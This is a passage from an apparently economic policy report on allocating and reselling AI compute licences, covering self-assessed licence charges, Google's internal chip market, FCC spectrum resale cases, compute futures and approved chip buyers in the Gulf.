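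A holding charge can also make a licence harder to sell. Operators previously had to pay all the fee instalments due before they could trade a licence. Ofcom's *Decision to amend the Mobile Trading Regulations* (2025) removed that requirement to make trades easier.

The operators' trade body, Mobile UK, argues that moving away from full market-value fees would promote investment. An operator owes the same fee however many masts it builds, so the fee does not make an extra mast less profitable, though it leaves less cash to build one. Ofcom thinks the government should put some of the fee income into a fund for networks if it wants more investment. Discounts for operators that promise to build would weaken their reason to give up spectrum they don't need.

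A regulator could estimate a fee for compute licences from the price of renting chips, but that price also covers the chip, the building and the electricity. Rents can also change within months, as H100 rents did in 2025–26, so an annual fee on compute could easily be badly wrong within a year. Ofcom, by contrast, went seven years between reviews of its 900 and 1800 MHz fees, adjusting them only for inflation.

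### Letting the holder name the price

The economist Arnold Harberger suggested in the 1960s that property owners should declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that amount and have to sell to anyone who offers it. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, proposed the same rule for government licences. The holder names a price, p, pays a share of it, τ, in each period, and must sell to anyone who offers p. A higher price makes a forced sale less likely but raises the holder's charge. The regulator does not have to estimate what the licence is worth.

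Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang (2017) called this a depreciating licence in *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*. If τ is 10% a year, the holder in effect buys back a tenth of the licence from the government every year.

Suppose a licence is worth 40 to its holder. One possible buyer will appear, and the licence is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to that buyer. The holder doesn't know the amount, but the chance that it is at least p is 1 − p/100. If the holder names p, it can expect to end up with

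p(1 − p/100) + 40(p/100) − τp.

The first term is the price times the chance of a sale. The second is the value of the licence to the holder times the chance of keeping it, and the last is the charge. The holder does best by naming

p = 70 − 50τ.

| τ | Best price | Chance of a sale | Charge | Average value of the licence to whoever ends up with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30% | 0 | 53.5 |
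| 0.2 | 60 | 40% | 12 | 56.0 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 50% | 20 | 57.5 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60% | 24 | 58.0 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 70% | 24 | 57.5 |

With no charge, the holder asks 70 and turns away every buyer who values the licence at between 40 and 70, although all of them would make better use of it. At a τ of 0.6, the holder names its true value, and the licence changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the holder does. Above 0.6, the holder names less than its true value to reduce the charge, and sometimes loses the licence to a buyer who values it less. Raising τ from 0 to 0.2 achieves more than half of the possible gain, because the first extra sales go to the buyers who value the licence most among those previously turned away.

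The best rate in the example, 0.6, is also the chance of a sale at a price of 40. Weyl and Zhang proved that this holds generally, and that a holder names its true value when the rate τ equals the chance of a sale at that price. In effect, the holder buys a share τ of the licence from the government and sells a share equal to the chance of a sale to buyers, both at the price it names. When the two shares are equal, the holder gains nothing by naming a price above or below its true value.

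Different holders need different rates, however. A company with no power supply, which gets no value from the licence, would ask 50 without a charge and 40 when τ is 0.2, still turning away many buyers who could use the licence. A developer that values the licence at 80 would ask exactly 80 when τ is 0.2. At 0.6 it would ask only 60, and half of the buyers willing to pay that would value the licence less than it does. If the charge were high enough to make the idle company ask a price close to zero, companies that use their licences well would therefore lose them too.

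### How high the charge should be

A τ of 0.6 suits the example because a possible buyer is certain to appear in each period, but most real assets are sold much less often. Weyl and Zhang simulated a market in which owners sell about 5% of assets each year when there is no charge. They found that an annual charge of 2.5% was close to the best rate and raised the value people got from the assets by about 4%. As a rule of thumb, they recommend setting the rate at half the share of similar assets sold each year.

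Milgrom and colleagues suggested that companies holding licences in an American radio band pay an annual fee of 10% to 20% of the price they name for the licence. At 10%, a company that names a price of $50 million to deter buyers pays $5 million a year for as long as it keeps the licence idle.

No data exist on how often companies would sell compute licences, so the rule of thumb gives no figure for them. The simulations suggest that the scheme would work less well if holders often lost the ability to deploy. In the main version, a licence gradually becomes less valuable to its holder, and a charge of 2.5% produces a gain of 3.9%. In another version, its value to the holder can suddenly drop to zero, as it might for a developer whose grid connection falls through. The gain is then only 2.7%, because a single rate has to suit both holders with no use for their licences and holders that need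 them badly.

The charge's benefit also shrinks as the number of buyers grows. If fifty companies want a licence, one of them will probably meet even a high asking price, so the charge would prevent fewer failed sales. It would help more with licences that only a handful of developers could use.

These figures all come from simulations. The largest recent experiment with self-assessed prices that Weyl and Zhang knew of was in Taiwan, where only the government could force a sale. Ofcom has looked at depreciating licences for British spectrum but described them as untested in its 2024 review.

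### Investment and interrupted work

The charge falls on the full price of a licence, including any improvements the holder has made. If the charge is 10% and the holder of a fishing licence makes the fishery worth 100 more to everyone, the holder keeps only 90 and so will skip the improvement if it costs 95. The charge discourages work more when the benefits come later, because the holder pays it every year until then. At 10% a year, the holder keeps only about 53% of a benefit that arrives in five years.

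Weyl and Zhang (2021), in *Depreciating Licenses*, reply that a small charge prevents only investments that were barely worth making, while the extra sales it causes are very valuable. They also suggest charging little in the first few years, when holders need to invest most, and raising the rate afterwards. The regulator could require some investments, as the FCC does with its build-out rules, but it may not know which ones are worthwhile. Milgrom and colleagues add that a holder can protect a large investment by naming a higher price and paying a somewhat higher charge. A comparison of several countries, commissioned by Ofcom, found no evidence that operators with longer licences invest more. The danger to investment may therefore be smaller than the theory implies, though the comparison doesn't rule it out.

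The objection is weaker for a licence that only gives permission to run chips, because the holder can do little to improve a permission. The holder keeps its data centre when the licence is sold. Weyl and Zhang do not regard spending on preparing to use a licence as a problem, since a company likely to sell its licence should spend less on such preparation.

But a forced sale could still leave a developer with chips it is not allowed to use, perhaps in the middle of a training run. If the licence is worth 40 and the developer would also lose unfinished work worth 30, it has to name a price of at least 70 to avoid a loss. At a rate of 10%, that raises its charge from 4 to 7, which is a poor way to protect work that will be finished in six weeks.

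Weyl and Zhang's later design would handle this better, because it replaces the standing obligation to sell with an auction at regular intervals. Before each auction, a share τ of the licence returns to the government. Suppose τ is 0.1, the holder bids 40 and one other company bids 70. The other company wins and pays the second-highest bid, 40, of which the holder gets 36 and the government 4. If the holder bids 80, it keeps the licence and pays the government a tenth of the other company's bid, or 7. Developers could schedule their training runs between auctions. Milgrom and colleagues proposed a similar auction for spectrum every three years, but three years is more than half the useful life of many chips.

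### Predatory buyers and holders without cash

A rich developer could use the forced-sale rule to take a competitor's licence and stop its work. Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, acknowledge that forced sales may disrupt owners' planning. The competitor can defend itself by naming a higher price, but this raises the charge it pays, so the threat of a purchase alone makes its licence more expensive to keep. After a purchase, the rich developer would have to pay the charge too, on a price high enough to stop the competitor from buying the licence back, but it could afford this if it were protecting a large market.

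Weyl and Zhang come closest to an answer in a footnote to *Depreciating Licenses*. Their model assumes that an asset's ownership doesn't affect third parties. Where it does, they suggest that the regulator could subsidise some bids and penalise others. A compute regulator would then have to decide which buyers were predatory, although part of the scheme's appeal is that it spares officials such judgements. A cap on each company's undeployed licences would be simpler, and would at least stop a buyer from collecting licences and leaving them idle.

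Some holders would struggle to pay the charge, because a start-up may owe it for years before it has any income. But the charge also lowers the price of the licence. Suppose a licence earns 10 a year, and everyone values money received next year at 5% less than money today. With no charge, the licence sells for 200. With an annual charge of 10% of its price, it sells for about 69, and the holder then owes 6.9 a year. The total cost over time is the same, but the start-up needs only about a third as much cash at the outset.

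The holder also bears less risk, since its charge falls if the licence loses value. With a depreciating licence, NextWave could have named a lower price and paid less when the value of its spectrum collapsed. But a start-up short of cash may name too low a price to reduce its charge, and lose its licence to a richer company that has less use for it.

A holder might also name a low price and then deter buyers by making the purchase less valuable to them, perhaps by committing its chips to long contracts. Weyl and Zhang expect this to be rare at the rates they recommend. At those rates, most holders name a price above what the licence is worth to them, so they are glad to sell.

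Holders of restricted chips could hardly be required to sell to anyone who asked, so the rule would have to cover only buyers the government had already approved. The rule suits model-access licences even less, because one customer seldom has to give up access to make room for another.

### Google's market in training chips

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internal market in computing time at Google. The market divides several hundred thousand AI chips among teams throughout the company, mainly for training. Google used to assign chips to each business unit and team every three or six months. A team that suddenly needed more had to negotiate with an administrator, who had to find another team to take them from.

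Teams now bid for chips with credits. Senior administrators give each business unit a weight, which fixes its total buying power, and the unit's own administrators give its teams a steady income of credits. If a unit issues twice as many credits without a higher weight, each credit buys half as much. Administrators can raise one team's income without deciding who should lose chips, because slightly higher prices spread the loss over everyone.

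Staff rank their jobs by priority and can set a maximum price for each one. Software then works out a bid from the team's job list, savings and income, so staff don't have to bid by hand. About once a minute, the market finds the price for each type of chip at which the teams' demand matches the supply. A team gets the number of chips it wants or the number its bid can buy at that price, whichever is smaller.

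Suppose there are 60 chips, and three teams that each want 40 bid 60, 30 and 10 credits. The bids add up to 100 credits, so the price is 100/60, or about 1.67 credits per chip. The teams get 36, 18 and 6 chips. If the team bidding 60 needs only 10 chips, the price falls to 0.8. The other two teams now get 37.5 and 12.5 chips, and all 60 are still in use. (Real jobs need whole chips, often in blocks of a particular shape, which the market leaves to the scheduling software.)

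The team that needed only 10 chips pays 8 credits for them instead of 60 for its earlier 36, and can save the remaining credits for a busier week. Under the old system, it would have gained nothing by giving up the other 26 chips, and might have had trouble getting them back.

Google deducts credits every five minutes for the chips that each team's jobs have occupied, so a researcher who leaves an idle session open keeps using up credits. This directly addresses the hoarding by researchers reported at some AI companies. The charge differs from an ordinary holding charge because a team that occupies no chips owes nothing.

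A team may bid only as much as it could keep paying for the next 120 minutes. With 1,200 credits saved and no new income, it could bid at most 10 credits a minute. Without this rule, a team could put all its savings into one minute's bid, take chips from everyone else and then run out of credits. The rule also steadies prices, which teams use to decide when to start a job.

Google could have given each team a budget of chip-hours instead, as supercomputing centres do. Sivan and colleagues show why this might not work as well. Suppose two teams share two chips for two days. One team has urgent work on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and each has only trivial work on its other day. An equal split every day gives each team one chip on its urgent day. If the teams can bid, each gets both chips on that day and does twice as much urgent work.

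Some business units bought chips before the market existed and still get cheap access to them. If a unit owns 20 chips and buys 40 more from the market at 1.5 credits each, it spreads the cost over all 60, so its teams pay 1 credit per chip. Its teams therefore have less reason to economise than teams in a unit that owns no chips.

### Busier chips

Sivan and colleagues compared the use of one popular type of chip in the market and in a conventional pool of similar size. Jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the market and 75% in the conventional pool. Opportunistic jobs, which run on spare chips without priority, occupied 5.67% in the market and 33.5% in the conventional pool. If these are all shares of total capacity, work that Google had given priority occupied about 87% of the chips in the market, compared with 42% in the conventional pool.

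The market also put new hardware to use faster. When Google added a new type of chip to both pools, teams in the market took up the new capacity almost as quickly as it arrived, while use in the conventional pool lagged well behind. Nobody had to announce the new chips widely, because teams noticed that they were cheap. Their price then rose nearly to that of a similar older chip.

Part of the benefit came from chips that Google already had but had found hard to use. Chips often arrive weeks before the business unit due to receive them can start paying for them, and Google keeps others in reserve for surges in customer traffic. The market can lend these chips out because it can take them back within minutes. Over ten weeks, they increased the market's capacity by at least 25%. A licensing body could similarly lend out machines whose licences have not yet started, if the borrowers could tolerate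 interruptions.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to prices. Google did not assign teams to the two pools at random, and the market is designed for training jobs that can stop and restart, which are easier to fit into gaps. The market also shares chips between business units, and a free queue covering the whole company might have filled many of the same gaps. All the authors work at Google, and the occupancy figures cover one type of chip. Occupancy also doesn't measure useful work, which may not have risen by the same 24% as the number of occupied chips.

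Because the market constantly reallocates chips, jobs lose them to other teams somewhat more often than in a conventional pool. About a tenth of the time, the market awards a team chips but too few are free where its job has to run.

### Rival companies bidding money

A team's credits reflect how important Google's managers think its work is. Managers can give a small but promising project more credits if they want it to have more chips. Developers bidding money would instead depend on what their owners and lenders gave them, so a rich company with a fairly unimportant job could outbid a poor one with an excellent idea. Google's credits have some connection to money, because business units pay for their share of buying power with money they could have spent on staff or equipment. But all of that money is Google's, and its managers can settle any disagreement about who should have more.

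Google's staff must also follow a policy against deliberately disrupting other teams, but rival developers would have good reason to break such a rule. In the example with 60 chips, the team that needs only 10 could claim to need 40 and run pointless jobs on the extra chips it won. It would then pay 60 credits instead of 8, and the other teams would get 24 chips in total instead of 50. A Google team that did this would waste credits it could use later, but a developer bidding dollars might pay the extra $52 if slowing down its competitors was worth more than that.

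Sivan and colleagues warn of a cheaper trick, in which a team could request a job so large that it will probably never run, and set it to fail immediately if it does. The bid drives up the price for everyone else, but the team pays nothing because its job never occupies a chip. Charging for the chips a team wins would discourage this, but teams would then sometimes pay for chips that the scheduler failed to give them. A business unit could also manipulate the credits themselves. If it lets its teams save 500 credits and then issues new ones at a tenth of the old rate, each credit buys ten times as much, including the 500 already saved. Google limits how much a team can bid, partly to stop teams from hoarding credits and then spending them all at once.

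The proof that the market is efficient assumes that no single team can move the price. That is reasonable when thousands of people at one company are bidding, but less so when four or five developers want most of a country's chips. Those developers would also have to trust one another's jobs on the same machines, because chips would pass between competitors at a minute's notice. Google controls every chip in its market and can see which jobs each one is running, while a regulator would have to rely on reports from the companies.

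Google's design would be easier to copy in a public computing service for researchers. The service could give each university team credits instead of a fixed number of hours, so that a team able to wait for a quiet week would get more computing for its credits. Rich companies couldn't outbid the researchers if the credits were not for sale. Officials would still have to decide how many credits each team should get, and unlike Google's managers, they would be choosing between teams that work for different institutions.

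## Resale and leasing on a secondary market

Google can take chips back from a team within minutes because it owns them, but a government that has issued a licence usually has to wait until the holder agrees to sell or lease it. The economist Ronald Coase argued for allowing such sales in 1959, proposing that the US government sell radio frequencies and let their owners trade them. If a compute licence is worth 30 to its holder and 90 to a rival, both gain from a sale at any price in between. The licence should therefore reach the rival even if an official first gave it to the wrong company.

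Coase knew that trading has costs. If they are high enough, whoever gets the licence first will keep it.

### When a worthwhile sale fails

Buyers and sellers often don't know what the other side would accept. The holder might ask for 95 in the hope that the rival is desperate, and the rival might walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no method of bargaining can complete every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy if each side keeps its own value private and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both.

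Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to its holder, and likewise to the only possible buyer. Under the best method available, they complete a sale only if the buyer values the licence at least 25 more than the holder does. About 44% of worthwhile sales then fail, but these are the sales with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the total benefit.

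Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that bargaining can succeed completely if the parties start with shares in an asset instead of one party owning all of it. Weyl and Zhang's depreciating licence uses this idea, since part of the licence returns to the government before each auction. More buyers and sellers also help, because a seller that asks too much loses the customer to another seller. Resale should therefore work better for ordinary computing time, which many companies sell, than for a licence that only three or four developers could use.

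### Bidding in order to resell

The prospect of resale also affects who wins the first auction. *Auctions with Private Uncertainty and Resale Opportunities* (Haile, 2003) studies bidders who have only a rough idea of an item's value to them and learn more afterwards. Resale can raise their bids, because a winner can sell the item, or lower them, because a loser can buy it later. Haile had earlier found signs of this behaviour in US government timber auctions.

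Take a developer that values using a licence at 30. It expects a three-in-four chance of reselling the licence at 70 to a rival that values it at 90, and otherwise it will use the licence itself. It can therefore bid up to

¾ × 70 + ¼ × 30 = 60,

which is twice what the licence is worth to it. The rival, meanwhile, has less reason to bid high. If it loses the auction, it still has a three-in-four chance of buying at 70 and gaining 20, so losing is worth 15 to it. It will bid no more than 75, although it values the licence at 90.

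The rival still wins if it bids with enough money. The developer wins if the rival has less than 60 in cash, has not yet qualified to bid, or hasn't yet realised how much it needs the licence. If resale then fails, the developer keeps a licence that it values at 30 and the rival values at 90. The expected loss is a quarter of that difference of 60, or 15.

But a ban on resale could be worse. If the third company values the licence at 50, it would win under a ban and the licence would produce 50. With resale allowed, the developer wins and the licence produces 75 on average. The developer can outbid the third company only because it will probably sell the licence to a better user.

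This defence of speculation assumes that bidding pushes up the price. *Speculation in Standard Auctions with Resale* (Garratt and Tröger, 2006) showed that it may not. A speculator who everyone knows has no use for the item can still win and profit in an open auction, or in one where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

A simplified auction with one speculator and one developer shows how resale can leave a licence idle. The developer's value for the licence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the winner pays the other side's bid. The speculator bids 100. The developer cannot win at a price worth paying, so it bids nothing and waits to buy from the speculator. The speculator gets the licence free and offers it for 50. The developer accepts half the time, and otherwise the licence sits idle. The speculator makes 25 on average, while the average value of the licence's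 use falls from 50 to 37.5.

The same auction could also end well, with the developer bidding its true value and the speculator staying out. We can't tell from theory which outcome to expect. Garratt and Tröger found that speculators may also win first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but cannot profit from them. In the simplified case, a minimum price above 25 would make the speculator's plan unprofitable.

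A company that gets its licence free has even more to gain from resale. Airlines usually get slots at London's Heathrow airport free, but Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million in 2016 for the right to one daily take-off and landing there.

### Six rules for letting go of a licence

Regulators have tried several ways to let licences move without rewarding speculators too much.

| Rule | Example | Option for a holder that cannot deploy | Main weakness |
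|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly free transfer | Heathrow slots | Sell at once | The holder keeps any windfall |
| Regulator's approval | EchoStar's licences | Sell after a review | Delay |
| Leasing | US spectrum since 2003 | Let another company use the licence for a time | The holder may prefer to wait |
| Repayment of subsidies | US small-business credits | Sell, but repay the discount | It pays to wait until the repayment period ends |
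| Profit sharing | NextWave's settlement | Sell and keep part of the gain | It blocks some worthwhile sales |
| Surrender or buy-back | US television channels | Return the licence, perhaps for money | A generous refund encourages reckless bids |

Requiring approval lets the regulator stop a sale to a company that wants to shut out competitors. Approval of EchoStar's sales took more than eight months, and the same wait would take up about 14% of the life of a chip that is useful for five years.

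Leasing a spectrum licence can be quicker than selling it. Before 2003, a US licence holder generally had to keep close control of any transmitters that another company ran on its frequencies, or get the FCC's approval for a transfer. In 2003 the FCC created two kinds of lease. In the first, the holder stays responsible for how its customer uses the spectrum and only has to notify the FCC. In the second, the customer takes control and the FCC has to approve the lease, through a faster procedure than for a sale. In 2004 the FCC began processing routine leases with almost no delay.

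A spectrum licence holder that grants a longer lease can count the lessee's network towards its own build-out requirement, which gives a company near its deadline a strong reason to find a lessee that can build. A compute regulator could offer the same option to a developer whose grid connection is late. But holders do not always use their right to lease. EchoStar left its 3.45 GHz spectrum idle until it had agreed to a sale, although leasing had been legal for two decades.

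Profit sharing can prevent sales that ought to happen. Suppose a holder paid 10 for a licence that is now worth 30 to it, and another company offers 40. If the holder must give up half its profit, it pays 15 and keeps 25, which is less than the licence is worth to it, so it refuses. The rule would do less harm if it covered only licences the holder had failed to deploy, since those are usually worth less to their holders.

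In an auction in 2016 and 2017, the FCC paid television stations about $10 billion to give up channels and sold the frequencies to mobile companies for about $19.8 billion. This worked well for stations that had held their channels for years. But promising to buy back a newly auctioned licence at full price would encourage the wrong bidders. In the earlier example of deposits, developer B has an even chance of deploying and earning 100, while A is certain to earn 80. If B can return the licence and lose only a share f of its bid, it can bid up to 100 / (1 + f). With a full refund, B can bid up to 100 and beat A. The issuing body would have to keep more than a quarter of the price for A to win.

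### Small companies backed by Dish

The FCC's "unjust enrichment" rule stops small businesses from profiting from their bidding-credit discounts by reselling licences. Suppose a company bids 100 with a 25% credit. If it sells the licence in the first two years to a company that does not qualify for a credit, it must repay all 25 with interest. The repayment falls to 18.75 in the third year, 12.5 in the fourth and 6.25 in the fifth, with nothing due after that. Leasing to a larger company can also trigger repayment. The holder can keep any other profit from the sale.

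This schedule can encourage idle holding, because a company that can't deploy saves money by waiting to sell. The delay would be more wasteful for chips than for spectrum, so a compute regulator could demand the whole discount back whenever a company sells an undeployed licence.

A large company can also try to avoid the rule by controlling the small bidder from the start. In the AWS-3 auction, which ended in January 2015, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless won 702 licences with bids of about $13.3 billion. Each claimed a 25% credit as a very small business, and the two credits totalled $3.3 billion. Dish, with annual revenue of about $14 billion, owned 85% of each company and had supplied nearly all their money. Both companies could require Dish to buy out their other owners after five years, when they would no longer have to repay the credits.

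In August 2015 the FCC ruled that Dish controlled both companies and refused them the credits. The companies then declined to pay for 197 licences, for which they had bid about $3.4 billion, and paid in full for the other 505. Those 505 cost them almost as much as the roughly $10 billion they had planned to pay for all 702. They also owed an initial default penalty of $516 million.

A federal appeals court agreed in 2017 that Dish controlled the companies, but told the FCC to let them rewrite their agreements. The FCC found the new versions inadequate in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022. The 197 licences went back to the FCC and sat unused. In December 2024, more than nine years after the default, Congress ordered a new auction of them.

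The FCC saved the public $3.3 billion in discounts to Dish, but its default rules let the bidders choose which licences to abandon. It could have avoided much of the trouble by deciding before the auction who controlled the bidders, although that would have delayed the sale. In 2015 it limited the size of the discounts, with a cap of $150 million per small business in its next large auction. Discounts for small AI developers would raise the same question of control, since many of these developers depend on a large cloud company for both money and chips.

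### Private markets in compute

The AI Action Plan models a financial market for compute on the spot and forward markets for other commodities. Buyers in a spot market get the goods straight away, while those in a forward market agree a price now for later delivery. Market participants told MeriTalk in July 2025 that no such market existed for compute, but several companies now offer parts of one, so the government does not have to create a resale market from nothing.

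According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, the start-up Ornn finds spare GPUs at data centres and smaller cloud companies and passes them to start-ups that will pay for short contracts. Such brokers deal with sellers' preference for customers who commit for years, which Indian start-ups also complained about.

Compute Exchange started by helping customers buy reserved capacity and also offers ways to resell it. In July 2026 Compute Exchange (2026) opened a marketplace for used GPUs, mainly older models such as the H100 and A100. It said that buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, but these were requests rather than completed sales. The company tests used chips before a sale, which should reduce buyers' fear of getting worn-out hardware. If it publishes the results of an auction scheduled for 2 December 2026, they should give a better idea of how much capacity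 changes hands.

OneChronos is building its GPU auction with Auctionomics, a firm co-founded by the economist Paul Milgrom, who helped design the FCC's auction of television channels. Under the plan the two companies announced in July 2025, customers would agree privately on prices and capacity for future dates, and software would match their complicated requirements. In September 2025, Salmon (2025) reported in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* that the partners were hinting at an imminent launch. Easy resale makes every buyer a possible seller and lowers the risk of reserving a lot of GPU time.

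Salmon also describes how lower availability guarantees could create new spare capacity. Operators now promise customers 99.999% availability. If they promised 99% instead, they could cut electricity use when the grid is strained, and might get permission for bigger data centres. In most years they would then have more capacity than they had promised, and would need a way to sell it at the last minute.

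Even when there is a market, owners may leave machines idle rather than cut their prices. SMM's *910B2 inventory hits bottom, H200 long-term agreement falls below 100,000* describes 32 servers in eastern China with Huawei's 910B2 chips, of which 15 to 20 stood vacant between June and August 2026. The rent did not fall during that time, and after customers took 18 servers in August, it rose from 11,500 to 14,000 yuan a month. Perhaps nobody wanted the vacant servers earlier at any reasonable price, or perhaps the owner was right to wait, but those servers earned nothing in the meantime.

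### Futures that deliver no chips

Exchanges also want to sell compute futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract for Nvidia's H100 and another for the newer B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month, and companies could trade them for up to 36 months ahead. The contracts settle in cash against an index of rental prices.

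Suppose a start-up expects to rent 100 H100s next June, and buys 100 contracts for that month at $3 per hour. If the index ends at $3.50, the start-up receives

100 × 730 × $0.50 = $36,500,

which offsets its higher rent. But it still has to find the chips. Futures make it less risky to plan ahead or to finance a data centre, and the prices they reveal could help a regulator set a holding charge. They do not move an idle chip or licence to anyone who could use it.

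CME had hoped to begin trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures, had not approved them. The CFTC asked for public comments in August and had received more than 100 by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). CME's chief executive objected to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). Kalshi customers can bet on whether rents for B200 chips will reach a given price by a given day (Semafor, *The future of AI is an AI futures market*). Compute-price contracts with no expiry date were also trading outside the United States by August, according to *The Basis of Intelligence* (Cahill, 2026).

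Regulated compute futures were listed in Europe before the United States. On 3 December 2026, a trading venue under Cypriot supervision listed contracts for four Nvidia chips. Only professional traders can join the venue, according to the company press release *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue*. A second release, *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), gives 8 January 2027 as the end of the CFTC's current review period for CME's contracts. It is too early to say whether many companies will use the European contracts.

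The CFTC is worried that large suppliers could manipulate compute prices. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), it asks how to stop a supplier from influencing a price index by moving capacity away from a marketplace or refusing to trade while the index is being measured. The chance to influence an index in these ways could give companies a new reason to leave chips idle.

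For example, a cloud company might rent out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour and buy futures covering 30,000 chips for a month. Switching off 2,000 chips for that month would cost it about $4.4 million in rent. If the shortage raised prices by 25 cents an hour, the company would gain about $5.5 million on the futures and $1.5 million in extra rent. Limits on how many contracts one company can hold would make this less profitable, and the CFTC asks how it should set them. A regulator that issued compute licences would want to know what futures its licensees hold, as well as what chips they have.

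### Why one chip-hour differs from another

A spectrum licence defines what the buyer gets. Ten megahertz in a named band and city is the same right whoever holds it, although bands differ in how far their signals travel and a buyer may need new radios. "An hour on an H100" is a much less complete description, because the buyer also needs to know how fast the chips exchange data, how much storage comes with them and whether the supplier may interrupt the work.

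Research by Silicon Data, which compiles the index for CME's contracts, found that the performance of rented Nvidia GPUs can vary by as much as 38%, according to the news site Transformer. If two chips each rent for $3 an hour but one does 38% less work in that time, an hour's work on the faster chip would cost $4.84 on the slower one. SMM also notes that two versions of the H200 connect to other chips in different ways, so their rents are not directly comparable.

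Quantity is also hard to standardise. A thousand chip-hours could mean a thousand connected chips for one hour or one chip for a thousand hours, and a large training run can use only the first. Contract length matters too, since a customer with steady work may accept a five-year lease that would be useless to a start-up with one experiment.

Price publishers deal with these differences by narrowing what they measure. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy began publishing 16 daily American prices. They cover four chip models and two types of service, on-demand and interruptible, and are quoted per GPU-hour or per million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces). Compute Desk, whose indexes the European futures use, combines rental deals with published prices to estimate the cost of reserving a chip for one year.

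Both approaches leave gaps. The largest AI companies build their own data centres or negotiate secret contracts, and Transformer points out that an index based on smaller cloud companies may miss most of the market. A supplier could also report a high GPU price while secretly giving the customer cheap storage. The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be standardised or traded enough to support futures as other commodities do.

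Another possible weakness in CME's plan is that Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, is also chief executive of Compute Exchange, where people buy and sell the capacity and chips whose prices Silicon Data tracks. Nobody has shown that this affects the index, but a regulator using it to set licence charges would want an independent check.

Like computing time, electricity is hard to store, which makes it a closer comparison than spectrum in that respect. The energy company Enron tried and failed to create a market in internet capacity, which also cannot be stored. Transformer contrasts this failure with Enron's electricity trading, in which the company helped engineer shortages in California to raise prices. Compute futures would trade on supervised exchanges with money set aside against losses, but exchange rules do not control what a cloud company does with its machines.

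### Reselling capacity and reselling a licence

A company that resells capacity keeps its licence and lets a customer run jobs on its machines. The customer does not need a site or a power supply, and the company can use the machines again when the contract ends. This suits a licence holder that has working chips but too little to run on them, such as the Indian suppliers that may now sell to foreign customers.

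A company that sells its licence transfers only the permission, so the buyer must have or be able to get chips and electricity. The seller may be left with machines it can no longer legally run. A sale therefore suits a developer whose data centre was never built, but would be a poor choice for one that is short of work for a few months. If the regulator also allowed leases, a developer waiting six months for power could lease its licence for that time to a company with an empty data hall that already has power.

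Resold capacity can undermine a cap unless the rules specify whose limit it counts towards. A developer limited to owning 25,000 chips could rent 15,000 more and train a model on 40,000. The FCC deals with a similar problem by counting spectrum under long leases towards the holdings of both companies. That works for a limit on market power, but if the owner and the renter both had to give up a permit for the same computing, each rented hour would count twice against the national cap.

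A scheme that caps training should probably require the company that decides what the chips run to hold the permit. If the chips' owner held it instead, a developer could train a very large model on rented chips without a permit. To enforce the requirement on developers, the regulator would need cloud companies to report their largest customers, including any that rent through a broker. If it restricts chips for security reasons, it may also have to approve those customers or forbid resale.

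## Transfers when the holder had to be vetted: chips and restricted models

A spectrum regulator usually cares little who buys a licence, provided the buyer builds a network and does not dominate the market. By contrast, governments approve a buyer of restricted AI chips after checking who owns it, how it secures its machines and whom it serves, and those checks do not cover the next owner. If an approved company has no electricity to run its chips, selling them to the highest bidder would get them used but could defeat the purpose of the licence.

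A company that cannot use its licence at all could sell it to a vetted company that would earn 50 from it, or to an unvetted one that would earn 80. If there is a 5% chance that the unvetted company would cause harm of 2,000, the expected harm is 100, so selling to it is 20 worse than leaving the licence idle. The seller would still prefer that buyer, because the harm falls on other people. A rule that allows sales only to vetted companies produces 50, or 40 if the vetting costs 10. But if the chance of harm is only 1%, the expected harm is 20 and unrestricted resale produces 60. Vetting is therefore worthwhile only for licences that could do serious damage if misused.

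### Approved buyers in the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the US government approved chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing with them at the time.

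In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish those requirements and set a timetable for deliveries. A data centre's owner wants the chips to arrive just as the building is ready. Soliman estimates that a one-gigawatt site needs about 500,000 chips, so each approval would fill about 7% of it, or 70 megawatts.

Neither the statement nor the memo gives a figure for chips delivered or switched on, and the department announced no deadline for using the approvals. BIS should learn from the companies' reports how many chips are running, but the department did not promise to publish the numbers. The 35,000 is only a ceiling, and deliveries can fall far short of the approved amount, as they did with the H200 approvals for China.

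In the UAE, the US government has since begun to approve companies in advance instead of approving each export. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists recipients who can get advanced chips without a licence if every end user is also on the list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. UAE government agencies also qualify, but state-owned corporations do not.

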